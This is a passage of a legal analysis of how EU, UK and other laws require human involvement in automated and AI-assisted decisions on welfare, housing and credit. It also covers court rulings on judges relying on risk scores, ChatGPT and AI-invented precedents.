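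For most uses, neither article requires anyone to look at each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A benefits system needs only a person on the loop, so the AI Act would allow it to decide thousands of claims overnight under one supervisor. The GDPR still applies, because classifying a use as high-risk doesn't make it lawful under other laws. An authority therefore needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR to automate the decision, and must also arrange supervision under the AI Act. Where a national law authorises the automation and offers no human review, this supervision of the system could be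 the only human involvement that EU legislation clearly requires, and it doesn't entitle the claimant to talk to anyone.

The AI Act and Article 22 also cover different software. The AI Act applies to decision support, which Article 22 mostly does not cover. However, the Act does not apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt, which divided annual income by the number of pay periods and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment, would probably not count as an AI system, but Article 22 would apply to its notices if nobody checked them. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk category. A tool that sorts scanned letters by type could qualify for this exemption, but a fraud score could not, because a system in one of the listed areas that profiles people always counts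 as high-risk.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. A prisoner whose parole judge consulted a risk score without drawing strongly on it could therefore use Article 86 but not Article 22. The explanation doesn't by itself get the decision reconsidered, but it may give a lawyer grounds for an appeal.

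Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include welfare, migration, policing and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national regulators were late. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the member states gave their final approval in June, and the change has been law since July. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26 but depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems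 already in use comply. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is the general EU rule that matters, and governments have begun to loosen it.

### Britain drops the general ban

After Brexit, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Organisations may now use ordinary personal data to take decisions that are both solely automated and significant without relying on one of the old exceptions. They still need a lawful basis for using the data, as for any other processing, and a public authority still needs a legal power to act.

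Article 22B sets a stricter rule for sensitive data. A significant decision based even partly on such data may be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Sensitive data includes health data, so DWP would have to satisfy this rule if it wanted software alone to decide claims for Employment and Support Allowance from claimants' medical conditions. Nationality by itself does not count as sensitive data, although a tool that sorts people by nationality can do much the same harm as one that sorts them by ethnic origin.

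Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These duties apply to every significant decision that is solely automated, including one that a statute authorises. The British safeguards are broader here than the EU's minimum list, which doesn't cover decisions authorised by law. However, Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a government could weaken this central term without a new Act.

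DWP's assurance to Parliament that a human agent always makes the final decision to refuse a payment is a statement of policy. For decisions based solely on ordinary data, the reformed data protection law requires a human only if the claimant asks for one afterwards. The department could drop its policy, and the limit on automating these decisions would then depend on how many claimants ask for a human.

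### The Digital Omnibus and the fight over Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on data protection would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to it. A separate part led to the AI Act's new timetable.

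The Council of the EU's draft *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The sentence no longer states a right not to be subject to such a decision. The Commission also added that a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

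The governments at first resisted changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council seemed to have removed the change. Part of the proposal soon came back. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on the second draft, described a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the accompanying recital 38 accepts that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to take the decision. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, again starts from the person's right and keeps the same recital.

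According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, the governments' ambassadors were due to approve a text before the summer, but they took the item off their agenda and left the work to the Irish presidency. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. The German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions.

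The October position's implications for Article 22 have received little attention. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White's summary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but not Article 22. The May draft is a reasonable guide to the governments' thinking on automated decisions, though the wording could have changed by October.

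Parliament is further behind. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that its industry and civil liberties committees had adopted a draft report, and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. The final negotiations can begin only after that, and the existing Article 22 remains the law until they succeed.

### What the two sides disagree about

The Commission argues that, for legal certainty, the law should state openly that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, as Article 22 already permits them. The argument about contracts is stronger. People assessed loans and job applications long before computers existed, so if "necessary" meant that no human could take the decision, the contract exception would almost never apply. A company that offers instant credit at midnight could not be sure that it was acting legally.

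However, the existing test needn't be that strict. In their 2018 guidelines, the data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. On that approach, automated decisions can pass the test if human decisions are conceivable but not a realistic alternative.

Critics object to both changes. EDRi (2026) argues that moving from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions would weaken the safeguard. It also argues that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention a formality. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also objects to moving away from a general ban. It adds that the package would restrict the duty to inform people about the use of their data, making it harder for them to exercise their rights.

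The first change rewords a ban with exceptions as a permission with conditions, but the Commission's version keeps the same three grounds. Courts could still interpret those grounds differently, because they tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and expect whoever relies on one to justify it. A company using a permission starts from a better position. The critics are right that this matters, but mainly in borderline cases.

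The second change is more substantial. At present, a company has to show that its contract requires the decision to be automated. Under the Commission's wording, it seems enough that the contract requires a decision at all, which is true of nearly every loan or job. Recital 38 adds that a company with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the less intrusive one, but it doesn't require a comparison with human decision-making. The Council's compromise is milder in form, but on this point it gives companies much of what they would gain under the Commission's proposal.

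How much they gain will depend on where the clarification ends up. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favors more reform, objects that the Council has moved much of what survives into recitals and regulators' guidance. If the sentence about contracts stays in a recital, courts can use it to interpret Article 22, but it does not bind them as the article does. That would give supporters of the reform less certainty than they asked for, while opponents would have less protection than the text of the article suggests.

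The dispute matters less for decisions by the state than its prominence suggests. Decisions on benefits, asylum and detention don't rest on contracts, and the exception for decisions authorised by law has the same wording in the current GDPR, the Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft. The Council's draft also doesn't extend the minimum list of safeguards to laws that authorise automated decisions, which would have been the most useful amendment for people who deal with public authorities. The reform could still affect these people indirectly, because some public services depend on a contract, such as a tenancy in social housing. Under the draft's recital 43, the necessary changes to the directive on police and criminal justice are also to follow once the Omnibus is law.

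| Rule | Forbids | Permits | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Such decisions if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly consented to, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest, for contract and consent; "suitable measures" in an authorising law |
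| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for the listed uses) | High-risk systems that people cannot effectively oversee | High-risk systems, whether they support a decision or take it | A design that allows oversight; overseers with competence, training, authority and support; normally two people to confirm a remote biometric match |
| AI Act, Article 86 (little effect expected before December 2027) | Nothing | Decisions based on high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request |
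| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (since February 2026) | Solely automated significant decisions based on sensitive data, with exceptions | Most other solely automated decisions | Notice, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Commission's proposed Article 22 (not law) | Solely automated significant decisions outside the three existing grounds | Automation for a contract even if a human could decide | The same safeguards as the current Article 22 |
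| Council's draft of May 2026 (not law) | The same decisions as the current Article 22, again as a right | Automation for a contract even if it is not the only way to decide | The same safeguards as the current Article 22 |

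## How much human involvement does the law require?

The GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions, and the safeguards that replaced them in Britain, do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved. How much these rules limit automation therefore depends on how much that person has to do, and they would not limit it at all if a signature were enough.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and organisations must also provide it in some cases, such as when someone contests an automated decision. An authority that has an official review a case before the decision is made may therefore not have to offer the claimant human intervention afterwards. If that official does nothing useful and nobody finds out, the claimant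 gets no meaningful review before the decision and may get none after it.

The level of human involvement can determine whether a government needs new legislation. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority's advice on tax software, agencies may select risky cases automatically without a specific statute, provided that an official then meaningfully assesses whether the person should face any consequences. If the computer alone decides that, the agency needs a specific legal basis. A ministry could therefore avoid asking parliament for legislation if it passed off rubber-stamping as meaningful review.

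### A homelessness officer and a vulnerability tool

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, uses the example of a homelessness officer who works with a tool for assessing vulnerability. (He is not the Huq who argued against a general right to a human decision.) English councils owe their main housing duty only to homeless people in priority need, and one way to qualify is to be vulnerable, for instance because of mental illness. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that "vulnerable" means significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person would be if made homeless. An officer has to judge whether someone meets that test, because no formula settles it.

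Suppose the tool reads the application form and the council's records, and rates each applicant's vulnerability as low, medium or high. One applicant recently spent two months in a psychiatric hospital in another city. The council has no record of his stay and he is too ashamed to put it on the form, so the tool rates him low. The officer looks at the rating and the form, agrees with the rating, and signs the refusal.

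### What regulators look for

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines contain the basic test for human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it and consider all the relevant data. Anything less is "just a token gesture", and an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". For example, if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated.

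The homelessness officer has authority if the council lets her disagree with the tool in practice, and competence if she knows housing law. She probably fails the requirement on data, because she never looked for medical evidence beyond the form. A council could prove her authority with a job description and her competence with a training record, but neither document would show that she had opened the file. The guidelines don't explain how an outsider could tell whether she had.

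Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, turns the test into practical questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation. The Dutch authority stresses that the document is not a checklist. One question is whether reviewers can use information that the algorithm lacks. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. An algorithm might treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud where a person would notice a misplaced comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the address is protected. The homelessness officer would need to be free to ring the applicant or his doctor and to act on what she learned.

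The Dutch authority sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns about daily targets. It also considers whether reviewers can use their formal powers in practice. Staff at Polish job centres could override the algorithm's result but rarely did, because they feared punishment for mistakes. The job centres had given them a handbook stating that the system recorded every change they made.

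The Dutch authority also considers a check less meaningful when the output is already finished, because the algorithm has in effect already decided, though a thorough analysis at that stage can still be enough. Some respondents to the consultation wanted to go further. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the responses, records the view that an algorithm should never give a reviewer a final decision. A housing tool could meet that demand by listing an applicant's medical entries and past tenancies and leaving the conclusion to the officer, instead of supplying a rating such as "low".

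One way to test human involvement is to count overrides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends this only as a starting point, which is right, because the override rate alone doesn't show what share of the tool's errors reviewers catch. If officers overturn 1 in 100 ratings, they catch half of the errors when the tool gets 2 in 100 wrong, but only one in twenty when it gets 20 in 100 wrong. The same document suggests two better tests. One is to plant misleading data or outputs and see whether reviewers notice them. The other is to mix in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review is a risk.

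Some respondents objected that meaningful intervention is impossible when a machine-learning system finds patterns that nobody can explain to a reviewer. I think this is a little too strong when applied to the law's basic test, because an officer could ignore the rating, gather the evidence and judge for herself.

But she would then be doing the whole job again, and the tool would have saved her no time. The Dutch authority acknowledges that reviewers who lack insight into the algorithm have to redo the work. Its own 2024 advice is stricter, because it requires the official to know how the automated process works and how it affects the final decision.

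The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. The accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help for organisations.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applies a similar test. In its guidance on AI, it expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Under the reformed UK GDPR, anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. A vulnerability rating is profiling, so the more the officer relies on it, the harder it is for the council to show that the officer's involvement is meaningful. If the council cannot show this, the decision counts as solely automated, and the law still restricts such decisions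 when they are based on health data, which the tool uses.

### Reviewers for show

Rubber-stamping is hard for the law to address because it looks like compliance. The homelessness officer's refusal letter would look the same whether she had spent ten seconds or an hour on the case. Wagner developed his idea of quasi-automation partly from the example of moderators at a large social network, who were badly paid and typically had a few seconds for each piece of content. He concluded that they were involved partly to suggest human agency "when there is actually very little".

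Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, treat this gap as a problem in its own right. They distinguish whether a human has authority over a decision from whether one appears to. Appearances can also mislead in the other direction, since some services that present themselves as automated depend on people working out of sight. They argue that a false appearance makes it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with a system and for the public to govern automation. The man refused housing might challenge the officer's reasoning when he should have asked what data the tool had used.

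In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber employees had been meaningfully involved in deactivating drivers whom the company's software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had investigated the cases first, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic and had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The courts reached different conclusions about the same review process because the appeal judges expected more proof from the company.

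The court's rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola also addressed which effects are serious enough for Article 22 to apply. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary, the court took into account that the decisions affected drivers' work and income, or involved accusations that could cost them a taxi licence. It also took into account repeated decisions that each had a financial effect. Being refused housing would easily meet that standard.

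The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for fully automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The regulator's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed.

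Public authorities can struggle with the same burden of proof. The Dutch tax authority told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it used more than 100 selection tools. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the regulator complained that the tax authority's answers showed that, for some of them, human intervention was missing or nobody knew whether it took place. The law doesn't require intervention for every tool, because some selections have no significant effect on anyone. But an authority that doesn't know whether an official intervenes can't show that the intervention is meaningful.

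### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

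The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the German court's findings, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

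If a city in the EU used the vulnerability tool, bought its ratings from an outside company, and refused 97 of every 100 applicants rated low, the rating itself would probably count as the decision, even if officers signed the refusals. If the city refused only 60 of them, this would be much less clear, because the Court didn't say how strongly an authority has to draw on a score for the score to count as the decision. It also didn't say how to treat officers who examine every file carefully and agree with a very accurate tool 97 times out of 100. They arguably don't draw strongly on the rating, since they would have reached the same result without it, but the city would need good records to prove that.

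The judgment has other limits. It concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If the city runs the tool itself, there is no gap between two organisations to close, and the question is simply whether its officers are meaningfully involved. The Court also didn't ban credit scoring, but left the German court to determine whether national law validly authorised it. The judgment doesn't bind British courts because it came after Brexit, though they may take it into account.

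If a decision counts as automated, the person affected can ask how it was made. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

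Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* describes such explanations as meant to let people check their data and use their rights to challenge the decision. In the housing example, the applicant might learn that a recorded hospital stay would have raised his rating to medium, and he would then know which document to send. The same explanation could have helped the officer, and if the city can produce one for the applicant, it has little excuse for not showing it to her first.

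### The English duty to inquire

The test in data protection law is whether the officer was involved enough. Even if she was, English public law separately requires an authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. The leading case is *Tameside*, which began when a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to make them comprehensive. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to go ahead with the plan.

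Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. As Huq recounts, Lord Diplock thought the minister had not adequately informed himself.

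Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty covers the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The homelessness officer would have to ask about the man's health, because the form gives so little information, and find out whether the tool works. If its makers trained it on the council's past decisions, for example, it may have learned to identify people whom earlier officers refused rather than people who are vulnerable in law.

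One good reason to include the system is that its errors can affect many cases. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists this scalability of errors among the challenges that algorithms pose for administrative law. A tool that misses hospital stays outside the area will miss them for every applicant, and an officer who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

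The duty to inquire is fairly weak, though. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that authorities mainly decide for themselves what to investigate. Even if further inquiry would have been sensible, a decision made without it is unlawful only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

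Recent case law gives him some support. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a 2025 judgment which suggests that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry than previously thought when she detains people under immigration powers despite initial evidence of severe mental illness. That case concerned facts about the detainees, not software, so it shows only that courts can demand more when the stakes are high. It is not yet clear whether they will extend the duty to the reliability of a tool.

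Even if they do, the two parts of the duty would affect automation differently. A council can test a tool once and rely on the results for many applicants. If testing takes 300 hours, that is less than four minutes per person when the tool rates 5,000 people, and about 22 seconds when it rates 50,000. The time needed per person to inquire into individual circumstances doesn't fall in this way, because someone has to ask each applicant about his health.

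Enforcement is also uncertain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has acknowledged that judicial review may not be a suitable way to scrutinise automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *AI and public law*. The man who was refused housing would first have to discover that a tool had rated him. He would then need evidence of how well the tool worked, which the council might never have collected.

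## How far may a judge rely on a machine?

In England, a minister can usually leave a decision to civil servants, and a homelessness officer can act on facts that a colleague gathered. Judges have much less freedom to share their work. Constitutions give judicial power to courts made up of particular people, who swear an oath and must be independent of the government and of both parties. The judge who decides a case should also have heard it, and must give his or her own reasons. If a judge relies on a machine for part of the reasoning, that can undermine any of these duties, so the requirement of a human decision-maker is strictest in court.

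### Invented precedents in a judgment

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) began as a dispute about school fees. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, who sits temporarily and is usually a practising lawyer, ordered that the children stay at the private school. When the father tried to appeal, the acting judge ordered that the decision apply in the meantime. The father challenged that second order before three judges in Johannesburg.

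Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers handed in a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's second judgment (the table in the ruling has 12 entries). Some real cases had the wrong reference, and others had the right reference but a quotation that came partly from a different case. The acting judge also cited *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* in five paragraphs, but that case does not exist. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a law librarian confirmed it. Both sides also agreed that the mother's barrister hadn't supplied the false references, although the acting judge had credited her with some of them.

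All three judges dismissed the appeal on 31 July 2026. Justice Wright, with whom Justice Mahosi agreed, thought the order was correct and declined to address AI. Justice Opperman wrote a separate concurrence. She called AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the *Lubbe* case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. It would also have broken the acting judge's oath.

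*The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, discusses what appears to be the first statement by a South African judge that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional. The statement doesn't bind other courts, because the outcome of the case didn't depend on it. But the constitution gives it some support by providing for the appointment of a "woman or man" as a judicial officer, and the Constitutional Court has held that a fair hearing includes proper consideration of the case. If the court itself must consider the case, reasoning that comes from elsewhere is suspect.

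Opperman then reconsidered the father's appeal using real cases and agreed that the children should stay at their school. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge.

India's Supreme Court had taken a much harder line four weeks earlier in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a case about a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. In August 2024 an insolvency tribunal let the bank start proceedings against the guarantor. An appeal tribunal upheld the ruling and repeated six precedents from it without noticing anything wrong. The Supreme Court checked all six. Three didn't exist, and the other three references led to real judgments that didn't contain the quoted paragraphs. The bank said its lawyers hadn't cited any of them and the insolvency tribunal had found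 them through its own research.

The judges held that a decision resting on even an "iota" of invented precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the invented material affected the result. They set aside both rulings without considering whether the bank was right, and told the first tribunal to start again, preferably within two weeks.

Indian courts had not always been so strict. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents* describes an earlier case in which the Andhra Pradesh High Court realised that a trial court had relied on AI-generated judgments, recorded a word of caution, and decided the case on its merits anyway, much as Opperman did. The Supreme Court took up the case in early 2026 and called reliance on fake judgments misconduct, according to Telangana Today's *Supreme Court flags use of fake AI verdicts by trial court* (2026).

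India's rule gives judges a strong reason to check their references, but it harms parties who did nothing wrong. If the Johannesburg judges had applied it, the order keeping the children at their school would have lapsed, and the children might have had to leave mid-year because of a judge's careless citations.

A false citation is also a poor measure of whether the judge or the machine decided the case. One judge might think carefully about every argument and then let a chatbot add a single bad reference, while another might copy a whole ruling from a better tool that cites only real cases. India's rule strikes down the first judge's decision but not the second's. Invented cases are useful evidence of delegation for now, but AI tools are getting better at checking references, so courts may find fewer invented cases even if judges rely on AI more.

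### A risk score at sentencing

Judges in some American states were using risk scores long before chatbots existed. The leading case on them is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares an offender's criminal record and interview answers with data about other people. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation.

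Loomis argued that he couldn't test the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the judge should have sentenced him as an individual rather than as a member of a statistical group, and that the tool shouldn't take account of his sex. The court disagreed. It said he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that other information showed the score was wrong.

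However, the court restricted what judges may do with these scores. A judge may not use a score to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. A score may help the judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must include a warning to the judge about the score's limits, including that it identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk.

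One judge wrote separately to insist that a court may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. It is hard to say how the two differ. Loomis's sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. If so, the score was useless, but if a score changes a sentence, the judge has relied on it, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

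Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and prison, and chooses prison because of a high score. The judge can truthfully write that the crime was serious and the defendant's record was bad, and nobody reading the judgment can tell that the score made the difference. The first restriction is also hard to separate from the permitted use, since an offender who can't be supervised in the community will usually go to prison.

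The best defence of the ruling is that appeal courts review whether the stated reasons justify a sentence, not how the judge reached it. On that view, it doesn't matter much that the score decided the outcome if the other reasons would have been enough. This protects defendants from a sentence that only the score supports. It gives less protection to defendants for whom either a lighter or a harsher sentence would have been reasonable, and a score is most likely to affect the sentence in those cases.

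Another judge, also concurring, complained that the court hadn't understood COMPAS. She wrote that it "needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had refused to let the company that made the tool submit a brief.

### ChatGPT after the decision

Colombia's constitutional court has considered a case in which a judge openly used ChatGPT. The mother of an autistic boy had sued a health insurer, which charged fees for his care and had not agreed to pay for his transport. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld a ruling in the boy's favour and copied into his judgment some questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

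In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional held that the judge's decision was valid because he had reached it before turning to ChatGPT, and so had not let the tool take over his function. He had already identified the relevant law and precedent and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's health care. But the court found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, since he had disclosed too little about how he used the tool and some of the information he copied was not entirely accurate.

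This test is flawed because the court inferred the order of events from the order of the written judgment. A judge could ask ChatGPT how to decide a case, accept the answer, and then write a judgment that begins with the law and mentions the chatbot near the end. That judgment would look the same as the one the court approved.

The court also set general rules, which the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, explains in an official guide. Judges may use AI for administration, to find case law, and to correct or summarise text if they supervise the result. They may not delegate interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence, giving reasons or reaching the decision. A decision made by an AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid. A judge may ask a general-purpose chatbot to describe something, but may not ask it how to resolve the case. The court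 recognised that this could add to a judge's workload, because the judge has to search for information with the tool and then verify it.

Drafting a judgment too early can also raise doubts about a court's neutrality. According to El Cronista, a Colombian court uploaded a signed draft judgment in a criminal case, with an analysis of the testimony and conclusions about the defendant's guilt. The court said it had uploaded the file by mistake and that the draft wasn't its final decision. The Supreme Court found passages in which generative AI had structured the analysis of the evidence. It transferred the case to another judge because the draft's existence raised reasonable doubts about the lower court's neutrality. Judges could always write drafts too early, but doing so is much more tempting when generative AI can produce one in a few minutes.

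### Rules that reserve decisions to people

Lawmakers have set different limits. One of the oldest rules is in France's 1978 data protection law, which bars courts from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For most other decisions with legal effects, it forbids automated processing only as the *sole* basis. The rule for courts has no such qualification, so a French judge probably couldn't use a score like COMPAS even as one factor. But the rule covers only evaluations of people, so it doesn't apply to a tool that drafts a ruling on the meaning of a contract.

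In both civil and criminal cases, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision about how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what ruling to make. It doesn't specify how the judge must reach those decisions, so a judge who reads a machine's draft and agrees with it has arguably still made the decision.

A 2025 Virginia statute covers decisions by judges and other officials, including those on pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing and parole. It requires the person responsible for each decision to make it, and prohibits any such decision without the involvement of a human decision-maker. The statute doesn't define how much involvement is enough, so it has no clear equivalent of the test of meaningful involvement in European data protection law.

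Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. Recitals aren't binding, and the Act's articles permit systems that help a judge research or apply the law, which they class as high-risk. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments before publication, don't count as high-risk.

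The most detailed rules, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), are still a draft and were open for public comment until July 2026. They would allow AI for transcription, translation, legal research and document summaries, among other things, with prior approval and human supervision. They would forbid courts to reach any outcome by algorithm alone and completely ban risk scores in court, including for bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses. Such a rule would stop Wisconsin's judges from using COMPAS, even with warnings attached.

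The draft isn't entirely consistent. It bans risk scores but would let an AI system advise on a sentence if a judge then evaluates the question independently. A judge could therefore receive a suggested sentence of five years in prison, but not an estimate of the defendant's chance of reoffending. The draft also lets the responsible officer skip verifying an AI output if they record their reasons in writing, which is hard to reconcile with the zero tolerance the Supreme Court of India announced in July. And it presumes that courts should adopt AI responsibly, so anyone who refuses to permit a system has to record reasons.

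In India, the Gujarat High Court has gone further on its own. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the court's new policy binds judges, staff and interns across the state's courts. According to Universidad de los Andes's summary of the *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*, they may not use AI to make decisions, reason, assess evidence or draft the substance of a judgment. They may still use it for administrative support and legal research under human supervision.

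| Judicial task | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
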